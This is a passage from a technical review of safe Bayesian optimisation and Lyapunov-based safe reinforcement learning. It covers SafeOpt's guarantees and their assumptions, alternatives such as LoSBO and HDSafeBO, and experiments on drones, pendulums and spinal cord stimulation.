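The original SafeOpt uses one function to measure both performance and safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a reward function f for performance and several separate safety functions g_i, each of which must stay at or above zero. For example, a safety function might be the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle during a flight, minus the minimum distance allowed. Every test measures all of these functions, and a setting is in the safe set only if it meets the requirement for every g_i.

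Their theorem assumes that every seed is safe, that the functions satisfy the RKHS norm bound and the Lipschitz constant, and that the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme errors are no more common than on some bell curve. For any accuracy ε > 0 and failure probability δ, the following two statements then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Safety: g_i(x_n) ≥ 0 for every safety function i and every test n.
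- Near-optimality: from some test n* onwards, the recommended setting has a reward within ε of the best reward in the safely reachable set.

The proof of safety first assumes that every confidence interval contains the true value, at all settings and all steps. The choice of multiplier ensures that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Under this assumption, the rest of the proof is a deterministic induction.

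The seeds are safe by assumption. Suppose every setting in S_{n−1} is safe, and consider a setting x′ in S_n. For each safety function g_i, there is a setting x in S_{n−1} with l_n(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0. The true value g_i(x) is at least l_n(x), and g_i can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) between x and x′. Therefore

g_i(x′) ≥ g_i(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ l_n(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0

Every setting in S_n is thus safe, and the algorithm tests only settings in S_n.

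The proof of near-optimality starts with a period in which the safe set does not grow. No new candidates appear during that time, and the algorithm keeps testing the one with the widest interval. Because the information capacity is limited, the widest interval shrinks to ε after a finite number of tests. At that point, either the safe set grows or it already contains everything that is safely reachable at accuracy ε. It can grow only finitely many times because the list of settings is finite. Once it stops growing, the intervals of the potential maximisers also narrow to ε, so the recommended setting is close enough to the best.

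The theorem's upper limit on n* is far too high to be useful in most experiments. If N is the number of settings that could be reached with perfect measurements, then in the single-function case n* is the smallest whole number satisfying

n* / (b_{n*}² γ_{n*}) ≥ 8(N + 1) / (ε² log(1 + 1/σ²))

With N = 100, ε = 0.1 and the same noise, B and δ as in the comparison of multipliers, n* is more than 700,000. That is too many flights for tuning two gains on a drone. The safety half of the theorem is more useful in practice because it applies from the first test.

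Neither half limits the reward lost along the way. Amani and colleagues address this with an algorithm that first tests seeds at random, then always picks the setting with the highest upper bound on reward among those it can certify as safe. They prove that its regret is sublinear if the first phase is long enough. They measure regret against the best setting whose safety value exceeds the threshold by at least ε.

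### What "safely reachable" leaves out

The safely reachable set can exclude some safe settings. It is built outward from the seeds, assuming that the value of each setting in the set is known to within ε. A setting x′ is added if f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x already in the set, and this step repeats until nothing more can be added. (With separate safety functions, each g_i has to satisfy the same condition.) Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm limited to this accuracy could use this kind of reasoning to establish that a setting outside the set is safe.

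The reachable set leaves out any safe region on the far side of an unsafe gap, a problem covered in the next section. It can also leave out safe settings with no gap in between. Suppose every setting on the rover's dial has a value of exactly 0.15, so the entire dial is safe. If the engineer assumes L = 2, a value of 0.15 covers a distance of only 0.075, so the reachable set contains only the seed. If the engineer assumes L = 1 for the same function, with ε = 0.05, each setting makes its neighbours reachable, and the set expands to cover the whole dial.

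A "near-optimal" result can therefore be much worse than the best safe setting, particularly if the seed barely meets the threshold or L is set too high. Setting L too low is more dangerous because the algorithm may then test unsafe settings.

Berkenkamp and colleagues give a version without a Lipschitz constant, in which a setting is safe if its own lower bounds are all above zero. Take the earlier Gaussian process with κ = 1, ℓ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and suppose four tests at one input average 1. With a margin of two standard deviations, the lower bound is 0.46 at that input, 0.15 at a distance of 0.3 and −0.20 at 0.5. The safe set extends to a distance of about 0.39, a limit that depends on the kernel instead of a Lipschitz constant.

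The safety proof is even shorter for this version. If all the intervals contain the true values, any setting with a lower bound above zero is safe. But the multiplier still has to be large enough for the intervals to contain those values, and it is harder to prove that this version explores everything it could safely reach. Sui and colleagues found a compromise that accepts a setting if it meets either safety criterion. They could still prove near-optimality, but with a weaker limit on the number of tests.

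### From recorded data to a flying drone

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data. One dataset had ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, and the algorithm had to find films a user liked without recommending any that the user rated below the overall average. When SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi*, which one user had given the top rating, its first four recommendations were all above this threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below it. Over 300 recommendations per user, SafeOpt went below the threshold very rarely.

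The other dataset came from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set safely, whereas GP-UCB soon chose configurations with responses below the threshold.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) then presented what it calls the first application of safe Bayesian optimisation to a real robot. In each five-second test, a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, had to move one metre and settle at its new position. The algorithm tuned two gains, which set how strongly the drone reacted to its position error and to its speed. It chose from 10,000 combinations, including some certain to cause a crash.

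The score penalised position errors, unwanted motion and strong control inputs. A controller counted as safe if it did not score much worse than the initial one, which was stable but slow. A threshold equal to the initial controller's score would have left no margin for judging neighbouring settings safe. The algorithm first tested three settings close to the initial gains, then spaced its tests more widely to expand the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best area. All 30 tests in this run, mentioned earlier, were safe, and the final controller was fast and smooth. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have begun with a pair of gains that made the drone unstable.

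This run tested the method but not the theorem, because the researchers used a constant margin of two standard deviations and the version without a Lipschitz constant. For 10,000 settings, the formula in Amani and colleagues' paper gives a multiplier of between 5.2 and 6.4 over 30 tests, rather than two. The run was also short. If each test had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, a run of 30 with no failures would still happen about 4% of the time.

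### When the drone crashed

In later experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a nonlinear controller with two other parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio. A small time constant makes the drone respond more aggressively. They now based the score only on how closely the drone followed its target position, and at first they again defined safety by the score alone.

The algorithm expanded into settings with very aggressive responses, which amplified the noise in the sensor measurements. The researchers stopped the experiment after the first serious crash. They attributed the crash to the safety constraint, because a controller could track well and still be unsafe. A larger multiplier would not necessarily have helped, since a dangerous controller can satisfy a constraint on the wrong quantity.

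They then added a separate safety function that limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, since a drone that oscillates around its target turns quickly. With this constraint, the algorithm stopped expanding before it violated the limit. It improved tracking by increasing the damping ratio, which allowed a slightly smaller time constant without excessive rotation.

In the next experiment, the drone followed a circle with a radius of one metre at one metre per second. The constraints were the same limit on angular velocity and a maximum average tracking error of 0.2 metres. Every test satisfied both constraints. The researchers then added speed as an input to the Gaussian process, so that they could use this data to tune the drone for higher speeds. At each stage, the algorithm chose the highest speed for which it had identified at least one safe setting. It reached 1.8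 metres per second, beyond which the tracking error would have exceeded its limit.

The guarantee for changing conditions, such as speed, also requires a known safe setting for every condition the algorithm encounters. If the weather or battery level put the drone in a condition without one, the theorem would not guarantee that any action was safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could then stop and request help from an expert.

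### Later uses

In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) credit the quadrotor work with bringing safe optimisation into robotics and control. Their review covers 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation, safe or otherwise, to tune controllers on real hardware. They also note that the field has no standard benchmark problems, which makes it hard to compare the safety records of different methods.

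Searching a grid of settings becomes slow as the number of parameters grows. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 combinations and four give 100 million. Finding expanders is especially slow in the version without a Lipschitz constant, because the algorithm has to recalculate the Gaussian process for each candidate as if it had already tested that setting. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) replaces the grid search with a series of numerical optimisation problems. On an industrial precision-motion system, this method tracked the target 30% better than an existing safe learning algorithm. It also needed about a seventh of the computation of methods that search the whole grid.

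*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) reports a hardware test in which the researchers tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a pendulum attached to the end of a rotating arm. The experiment had two safety constraints, and both measured values stayed above the threshold throughout. Like SafeOpt, the algorithm starts from a known safe setting, but it calculates its uncertainty bounds differently, so the result supports safe optimisation in general more than it supports SafeOpt's theorem.

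*Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a more informal approach used at the SuperKEKB particle accelerator in Japan, where bad settings can trigger an emergency shutdown of the particle beam. The tool changes the settings in small steps and gradually enlarges its search region in directions that improve the injection of particles. SafeOpt, by contrast, expands its region only where a confidence bound shows that doing so is safe.

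Wrong assumptions about noise can also invalidate the guarantee. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, observe that most safe algorithms assume sub-Gaussian noise of the same strength at every setting, which is not true of many real systems. If large measurement errors are more common than the model allows, a few misleading readings could make an unsafe setting look safe. Their algorithm instead uses noise samples to bound the noise with high probability, allowing for heavy tails and noise that varies between settings. They prove that the algorithm is safe under these broader conditions and test it by tuning a simulated robot arm.

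## What Gaussian-process safety assumes about the unknown function

SafeOpt's safety proof assumes that the seed points are safe and that the kernel suits the unknown function. It also assumes that the engineer knows a bound B on the function's RKHS norm, a Lipschitz constant L and a limit on the measurement noise.

### Seeds and kernels

The safety proof assumes that the seeds are safe, so it offers no protection if one is not. Engineers can take a seed from a controller that already works or from a simulation. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained control policies in simulation, then changed the simulated conditions, for example by adding wind to a lunar lander, and used the old policies as seeds. These policies were still safe, though no longer optimal. A strong enough wind could have made the lander crash in the first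 test.

If the kernel's length-scale is too long, the model's uncertainty is too low at settings far from those tested. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) gave a version of SafeOpt a length-scale four times the true one. They report unsafe tests in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 9.43% of runs on the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so one of these figures must be wrong, but both are far above the intended 1%. A length-scale one-fifth of the true one made the search less effective. Practitioners often refit the length-scale during the search, which the safety proof does not cover.

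### What the RKHS norm measures

The functions that a kernel can describe form its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The simplest are sums of bumps, where each bump is a copy of the kernel centred at some input c_i and multiplied by a weight a_i:

f(x) = a₁k(x, c₁) + … + a_n k(x, c_n)

The squared norm of f is the sum of a_i a_j k(c_i, c_j) over all i and j. With the squared exponential kernel and κ = 1, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1, and one of height 3 has norm 3. The other functions in the space are limits of weighted sums of kernel functions.

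Suppose an engineer tests a motor at settings 0 and 1, without noise, and gets a value of 1 both times. If κ and ℓ are both 1, the function with the smallest norm through these points is a gentle arch that reaches 1.10 at setting 0.5 and has a norm of 1.12. A function that fits both measurements equally well but dips to 0 at setting 0.5 has a norm of at least 6.4.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the standard error bound for noise-free measurements, which shows why this matters:

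|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) √(B² − ‖s‖²)

Here s is the smallest-norm function that passes through the measurements, ‖s‖ is its norm, and P(x) is the standard deviation of the Gaussian process at x. At setting 0.5, P is about 0.17. If the engineer assumes B = 2, the unknown function must be at least 0.81 there, but if the engineer assumes B = 6.4, it could be 0.

A third test at 0.5 would rule out this dip but not a narrower one at 0.25. A function can still dip between the tested settings no matter how many the engineer tests, and its norm grows without limit as the dip gets deeper or narrower. Measurements therefore give only a lower bound on the norm, but the safety proof needs an upper bound.

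Engineers cannot easily guess the norm from experience either, because it depends on the kernel. Wenzel and colleagues calculated norms for several simple functions under three Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential does. On the interval from −1 to 1, sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5 under the roughest kernel, 21.2 under the next and 64.7 under the smoothest. The function |x| has a norm of 1.53 under the roughest kernel but an infinite norm under the other two, because of its kink.

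Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy with a penalty on rapid oscillations. They found no way to derive a numerical upper bound from what an engineer would realistically know, except in trivial cases. Theorists still assume one. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) relaxes the usual assumption about noise but still requires a known B, a requirement it describes as common in the literature.

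### Guessing the multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues recommend a multiplier that the algorithm can calculate from its own tests:

b_t = B + (R/√λ) √(2 log(det(I + K_t/λ) / δ))

R is the sub-Gaussian bound on the noise, and λ is the noise variance in the Gaussian process. The norm bound B is the first term of the multiplier, so with B = 10 every interval extends more than ten standard deviations in each direction. All earlier implementations of SafeOpt and its variants had reportedly used a guessed multiplier instead, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4.

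The test of the guess of 2 used 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements for each. On average, the function left its confidence interval somewhere in about 27% of the sets. According to the paper, the measurements came only from inputs between 0 and 1 while the check covered −2 to 2, so some of these errors may have been far from any data.

A false interval does not always lead to an unsafe test, so they also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. "Final performance" in the table is the recommended setting's height above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best setting's height.

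| Method | Runs with an unsafe test | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

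With B = 2.5, the average risk was 0.859%, below the intended limit of 1%. But that limit should hold for every function, and one function had a risk of more than 13%.

If B is very high, the algorithm often cannot certify any setting beyond its seeds. Even with the correct B, 30% of runs could not get started. An engineer also cannot rely on trial and error on the real system to find a good multiplier, because those trials may be unsafe. A drone team that can tolerate a few crashes can tune the multiplier this way, but it is then no longer solving the problem SafeOpt was designed for.

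### Safety without the norm

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) is Fiedler and colleagues' alternative. It keeps SafeOpt's method of choosing tests but certifies settings without the Gaussian process. Let E be an upper limit on the size of any measurement error. After a measurement y at setting x, LoSBO adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

The true value at x is at least y − E, and the function can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) between x and x′, so the value at x′ is at least h. If the seeds, L and E are correct, every test is safe with certainty rather than with probability 1 − δ.

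A wrong kernel or norm therefore cannot make LoSBO unsafe and can only lead to poor choices among safe settings. Engineers may also change the multiplier freely. This is why LoSBO could use a multiplier of 2 in the experiments without any unsafe tests.

On the rover's dial, with L = 2 and a threshold of 0, suppose E is 0.1 and a test at setting 1.0 gives 0.65. LoSBO certifies the settings within (0.65 − 0.1)/2 = 0.275 of 1.0, which are 0.8 to 1.2. SafeOpt can narrow its interval by averaging repeated tests, but LoSBO subtracts the full E from each measurement, so repeating a test helps only if the new reading is higher. LoSBO makes little progress if the noise is large compared with the safety margin.

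The noise limit E must also be a true maximum, which Gaussian noise does not have. If an engineer sets E to three standard deviations, a reading will be too high by more than E about 0.13% of the time, which gives a 13% chance of at least one such reading in 100 tests. Not every such reading would lead to an unsafe test, but the proof no longer rules one out. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio et al., 2026) also uses bounded noise to get a bound that holds with certainty, but for functions in an RKHS.

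There is no proof that LoSBO will find a near-optimal setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they saw no such case in their experiments.

### Is a Lipschitz constant easier to know?

A Lipschitz constant is at least easier to understand. It limits the function's slope, in units such as metres of tracking error per unit of gain, and an engineer may be able to derive it from physics or from long experience with similar machines. Fiedler and colleagues point out that control engineers have used such limits for decades.

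Bounding the function's slope is also a weaker assumption than bounding its norm. A norm bound already limits how fast a function can change, a fact that Tokmak and colleagues use. For the squared exponential kernel with κ = 1, the slope can be at most B/ℓ. A slope bound does not imply a norm bound, since |x| has a slope of at most 1 everywhere but an infinite norm under the smoother Matérn kernels.

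A Lipschitz constant is no easier to learn from data, however. In the example with the hidden dip, both tests gave a value of 1, so the steepest slope the engineer has observed is zero. The function with the dip falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.5, so its slope must reach at least 2. Tokmak and colleagues object that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm, and that the noise limit is usually unknown too. Fiedler and colleagues agree that estimation is unsuitable here, because the tests used to make the estimate would already have to be safe.

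Functions also tend to be steepest near unsafe settings. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by a constant a at each step. If it starts one unit away, then after 100,000 steps it is 0.00005 units away with a = 0.9999 and about 22,000 units away with a = 1.0001. A Lipschitz constant based on the stable settings would be far too low at the boundary with the unstable ones, where its accuracy matters most.

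LoSBO's clean record does not settle the question, because the researchers gave it a correct L that nobody would have had in practice. They calculated the slope of each test function on a fine grid and added 10%. SafeOpt with B = 10 had an equally unrealistic advantage, so the comparison is fair. The results support using LoSBO where an engineer has good independent grounds for choosing L.

### Estimating the norm from data

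Another response is to estimate B during the search. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) combined such an estimate with a safe optimisation algorithm in *PACSBO* and tested it in simulation and on hardware. Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 algorithm adds a safety proof for the whole procedure.

At each step, it generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far but behave differently elsewhere, and calculates their norms. It then sets B to a value near the top of these norms, ignoring at most about the highest 8%. A neural network provides a second estimate, which can raise B but plays no part in the proof. As the measurements become denser, the random functions differ less and the estimate becomes tighter.

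The theorem has two levels of probability. With confidence 1 − κ, all tests are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where κ is the chance of an unlucky sample of random functions and γ is the permitted chance that B is too low. The experiments used κ = 1%, γ = 10% and δ = 1%, so the theorem guaranteed, with 99% confidence, only an 89% chance of a run with no unsafe tests. In a trial on 200 artificial functions, the estimate of B was too low in two cases, or 1%, compared with the permitted 10%.

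The theorem assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior. The engineer no longer guesses B, but someone still has to choose how many bumps the random functions have and how large their weights can be. If the real function has a sharper dip than these choices tend to produce, B may be too low. The trial on 200 functions could not reveal this, because the researchers also built those functions from bumps.

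The algorithm also calculates separate norms for small cubes around the points it tests, since a function may vary smoothly in one region and irregularly in another. On an artificial function with a norm of 5, it made no unsafe tests and found the best setting. SafeOpt made unsafe tests with B = 1 and did not find the best setting in time with B = 25. On a real Furuta pendulum, the new algorithm improved the controller in 30 iterations without an unsafe test.

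Wenzel and colleagues estimate the function's norm without using random functions. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, calculate the norm of s each time and extrapolate to an infinitely fine grid. For certain kernels and sufficiently smooth functions, they prove how fast the remaining error shrinks, and they use that rate to choose which curve to fit. One of their two methods is meant to give an upper bound. It reached or exceeded the true norm in 15 of the 16 cases where they knew the answer, and fell short by 0.00007 in the other.

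This accuracy required up to 513 noise-free measurements in one dimension and 6,561 in two, all at settings that were safe to test. That is reasonable for the application, which replaces a slow controller with a fast formula, because a computer can evaluate the slow controller at any setting without risk. The approach would not help with an untested drone, where the engineer needs B before making the measurements.

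### Safe settings beyond an unsafe gap

Even with a correct norm bound, SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe region to reach another safe one. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2022) removes this obstacle by assuming that danger always increases with one variable, such as the dose in a drug trial. Toxicity also depends on the patient's characteristics, possibly in a complicated way, but for many drugs it rises with the dose.

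They also assume that the lowest dose is safe for every type of patient. For each type, their algorithm finds the highest dose whose upper confidence bound on toxicity does not exceed the limit. Among the doses where the bound equals the limit, it tests the one with the most uncertain toxicity. If the bound exceeds the limit even at the lowest dose, the algorithm uses that dose anyway, because it is assumed to be safe.

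Every safe combination is then reachable. If a drug is safe at a moderate dose for young and old patients but not for middle-aged ones, SafeOpt might never extend that dose from the young to the old. Losalka and Scarlett's algorithm can start old patients on the lowest dose and increase it from there.

In effect, the single seed serves as a safe starting point for every type of patient. The algorithm still needs a known bound on the function's norm, and its guarantee would fail for a treatment that is harmful at low doses but safe at higher ones.

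GoSafe and its successor GoSafeOpt use a backup policy to deal with gaps. Losalka and Scarlett describe them as algorithms for systems that change over time, such as a moving robot. The robot can try a policy that nobody has certified, and the algorithm switches to a known safe backup if it detects an imminent violation. A trial in a new region can therefore end safely even if the new policy is bad.

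For this to work, the algorithm has to detect the danger early enough, and the backup policy has to be able to recover from the robot's state at that point. Neither is possible in every application. Losalka and Scarlett note that a doctor may be unable to reverse a dose after giving it.

### Many dimensions and a weaker kind of safety

All these methods become less effective as the number of parameters grows. According to Fiedler and colleagues, algorithms like SafeOpt are impractical with more than three parameters because they need a grid of settings. A coarser grid saves computation, but if the nearest untested setting is beyond the certified distance, the safe set cannot grow.

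Fiedler and colleagues have a version of LoSBO that uses no grid. The algorithm uses each measurement to certify a ball of settings as safe, then searches each ball with ordinary numerical optimisation. Tokmak and colleagues instead use a separate, finer grid in each local cube, and used this method to improve simulated robots with six and eight parameters.

With either method, a single test can still certify only a small part of a high-dimensional space. If each parameter ranges from 0 to 1, a ball with a radius of 0.3 covers 28% of a two-dimensional space but about 0.0015% of a ten-dimensional one.

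Wei and colleagues reach thousands of parameters with an algorithm called HDSafeBO, which reverses the usual rule for certification. SafeOpt requires a setting to be safe even if the model is too optimistic. HDSafeBO accepts a setting if it would be safe in an optimistic case, which means that its upper confidence bound is at or above the threshold:

μ(x) + βs(x) ≥ 0

A setting can pass even if the model predicts that it is unsafe. If the model is correct, the true value is at or above the upper bound with probability 1 − Φ(β), where Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below β. An accepted setting is certainly safe when its true value is that high, so it is safe with at least this probability. The guarantee is 50% for β = 0 and weaker for any higher β. For a guarantee above 50%, the algorithm has to use a lower bound instead.

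The experiments used β = 2, so the theorem guaranteed only a 2.3% chance that each setting was safe. On artificial functions with 1,000 parameters, 81% of HDSafeBO's tests were safe, compared with 77% to 78% for rival methods. SafeOpt could not expand beyond its initial settings. Wei and colleagues had set the safety threshold at −0.75, and if the functions varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1, about 77% of all settings were safe, so HDSafeBO did only slightly better than random choice.

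To limit risk further, the method searches only a box around the best safe setting found so far, shrinks the box after repeated failures, and compresses the parameters into fewer dimensions. In a simulated task where a hand had to turn a bottle upright, compression reduced 3,575 parameters to 325. The per-step guarantee holds after compression only if the distances between settings stay the same, and the neural networks that Wei and colleagues used for some tasks preserve those distances only approximately.

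HDSafeBO was also used to adjust spinal cord stimulation for a paralysed patient. Over a month, the algorithm recommended 441 of the 504 trials that followed an initial 132. Three of its recommendations caused large leg movements, which counted as unsafe, but none caused pain or physical damage. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles.

The rate of unsafe trials was low in large part because clinicians had restricted the search to electrode combinations consistent with clinical experience. Wei and colleagues warn that the algorithm's optimism may lead to more unsafe decisions on a completely unexplored problem.

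## Lyapunov functions as safety certificates for learning

SafeOpt assumes that every test starts fresh, but an agent that learns while it operates cannot reset between actions. For example, a motor balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that must stay upright, is too weak to push the rod back once it tilts past a certain angle. An action can therefore look harmless but make a fall unavoidable a few steps later, so the agent needs to know which states it can recover from.

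Control engineers use Lyapunov functions to check whether a system will settle at a target state. A Lyapunov function assigns every state a number, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the number falls at every step, the system is moving toward the target, much as a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom.

### Level sets and the region of attraction

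The level set V(c) contains every state x with v(x) ≤ c. Suppose that a policy makes v fall from every state in V(c) except the target itself. A system that starts in V(c) can never leave, because v would have to rise above c. If the dynamics are also Lipschitz continuous, the system converges to the target from every state in V(c), which makes V(c) a region of attraction. The engineer can establish this long-term behavior by checking only one step from each state in V(c).

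For example, let x be a rover's distance in metres from the centre of a track, negative on the left and positive on the right, and let v(x) = x². In one step, the steering policy changes x to 0.8x plus an unknown error. If the error is at most 0.1|x|, the rover is then at most 0.9|x| from the centre, so v falls to at most 0.81x². If the error can be as large as 0.25|x|, the distance may grow to 1.05|x| and v to 1.1025x², so v no longer serves as a certificate.

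The rover may still be stable in that case. For example, if the error always pushed it towards the centre, its next position would be 0.55x. But the engineer cannot prove stability with such a loose error bound. Any bound below 0.2|x| would be enough to prove it.

Models tend to be less accurate further from the target. Suppose the error bound is 0.1x², which is below 0.2|x| as long as the rover is less than two metres from the centre. The engineer can then certify any level set with c below 4. If new measurements halve the bound to 0.05x², the certified range grows to almost four metres on each side. An agent can therefore use data collected inside its certified region to enlarge it, provided that the dynamics are smooth enough for those data to be informative about states just outside.

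The certificate must hold throughout the level set. If the engineer cannot show that v falls at a distance of one metre, the certified region must stop short of one metre, even if v certainly falls at every greater distance.

### Learning the dynamics from inside the region

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, turned this idea into a learning algorithm. They split the dynamics into two parts:

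next state = h(x, a) + g(x, a)

Here a is the action, h is an existing model, for example from physics, and g is the unknown error of that model. A Gaussian process learns g from measurements. Its confidence bounds limit where the next state can be, and the Lipschitz constant of v converts this into a range for the next value of v. Let u_n(x, a) be the upper end of that range. If u_n(x, π(x)) is below v(x), the policy π decreases v from its value at x, even in the worst case within the confidence bounds.

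A computer cannot check infinitely many states one by one, so the algorithm checks a grid and adds a margin for the states in between. Suppose every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, and let L_v, L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of v, the dynamics and the policy. Between a grid point and a nearby state:

- v(x) differs by at most L_v τ.
- The next state differs by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, because both the state and the chosen action are slightly different.
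- The next value of v differs by at most L_v times that amount.

A grid point therefore passes the check if

u_n(x, π(x)) < v(x) − (L_v L_f(L_π + 1) + L_v)τ

If every grid point in V(c) passes, then v falls everywhere in V(c) with probability at least 1 − δ.

On the rover's track, the slope of v = x² is at most 4 within two metres of the centre. If moving the rover by one metre changes its next position by at most 0.9 metres, the margin is (4 × 0.9 + 4)τ = 7.6τ. If τ is one centimetre, v must fall by more than 0.076 to pass the check. With an error of at most 0.1|x|, v is certain to fall by at least 0.76 at two metres from the centre, but only by 0.0475 at half a metre, so the check fails there. With a grid ten times finer, the check fails only within 20 centimetres of the centre.

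However fine the grid, the decrease check fails close to the target, because v is almost zero there and cannot fall by a fixed amount. The proof therefore assumes that the decrease condition holds inside a small initial region.

The practical version of the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Adjust the policy to reduce its predicted long-run cost, with a penalty based on the worst-case change in v.
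2. Find the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes the check under the new policy.
3. Find the pairs of states in V(c) and actions for which u_n(x, a) ≤ c, so that the next state stays in V(c).
4. Choose the pair with the widest interval, use the policy to drive the system to that state, and try the action.
5. Add the measured next state to the Gaussian process.

If the first step goes wrong and the certified region shrinks, the engineer can go back to the previous policy.

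The policy has to make v fall, but an exploratory action only has to keep the system in the region. Suppose the rover is one metre from the centre and its certified region has c = 3.9. The rover may try a turn that could take it 1.8 metres out, because v would be at most 3.24 and the policy can bring it back from there. A turn that could take it 2.1 metres out is forbidden, because v could reach 4.41.

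### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers an idealised version of the algorithm that can find the best certifiable policy at each step. It relies on these assumptions:

- The system is deterministic, and the agent observes its full state with sub-Gaussian noise.
- The unknown part g satisfies a known RKHS norm bound for the chosen kernel.
- The engineer knows the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and v.
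- The engineer has a Lyapunov function v and an initial policy that stabilises the system in a small known region.

The following statements then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- At every step n, the certified level set lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
- No state-action pair that the algorithm may test takes the system out of that region.
- After a finite number of measurements n*, the algorithm can safely test everything that an ideal learner could. The ideal learner starts from the same seed set, has the same Lipschitz constants and measures the next value of v to within an accuracy ε.

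The proof follows the same pattern as SafeOpt's. If the confidence bounds contain the true dynamics, the grid check implies that v falls throughout V(c), so V(c) is a region of attraction. The condition u_n(x, a) ≤ c keeps the state inside V(c) after every tested action. The third statement follows as it does for SafeOpt, with state-action pairs in place of settings.

For a system with q state variables and N state-action pairs within the ideal learner's reach, n* is the smallest whole number satisfying

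n* / (β² γ) ≥ C q (N + 1) L_v² / ε²

Here β is the confidence multiplier and γ is the information capacity, both after n* measurements, and C depends only on the noise. The printed theorem divides by L_v² instead, but the proof multiplies by it, which makes sense because a steeper v should need more data.

The third statement also assumes that the agent can drive to any state in its certified region, which the paper acknowledges may be impossible in practice. The ideal learner uses the same v as the algorithm. Suppose the true region of attraction is an ellipse 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the level sets of v are circles. The largest circle that fits inside has a radius of one metre and covers only a tenth of the ellipse. By the theorem's standard, the algorithm would be fully successful if it certified that circle.

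Convergence also doesn't guarantee safety in every application. A drone can hit a wall on the way back to its target. The engineer has to exclude such hazards separately, for example by keeping c small enough that V(c) contains no walls.

### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque. They deliberately used a poor prior model h, which was linear, with too low a mass and no friction. A policy designed for this model applied too little torque and stabilized the pendulum only near the upright position. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

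After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one and was still inside the true region of attraction. The policy also controlled the pendulum much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

They used the policy's value function, here its expected future cost, as v. Without discounting, this value falls at each step by that step's cost, so it is a natural Lyapunov function if every state other than the target has a positive cost. With a discount factor γ, it falls only if the step's cost is more than (1 − γ)v(x). States that break this condition fail the grid check, which makes the certified region smaller but does not make the algorithm unsafe.

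The experiment tests the method more than the theorem. The theoretical confidence multiplier was too conservative for efficient learning, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed it at 2. With that value, the decrease condition holds with high probability at each state separately but not jointly across all states, and a failure at a single state can invalidate a region of attraction. The experiment also used a simulated system with only two state variables, an angle and its rate of change.

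### A Lyapunov function for a cost budget

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Chow, Nachum and colleagues use "Lyapunov function" to mean a function that limits how much expected harm an agent may still do, without reference to a target or a region. They regard hand-crafted functions as a major drawback of earlier Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning, which go back to Perkins and Barto (2002). Their own method computes the function from a policy.

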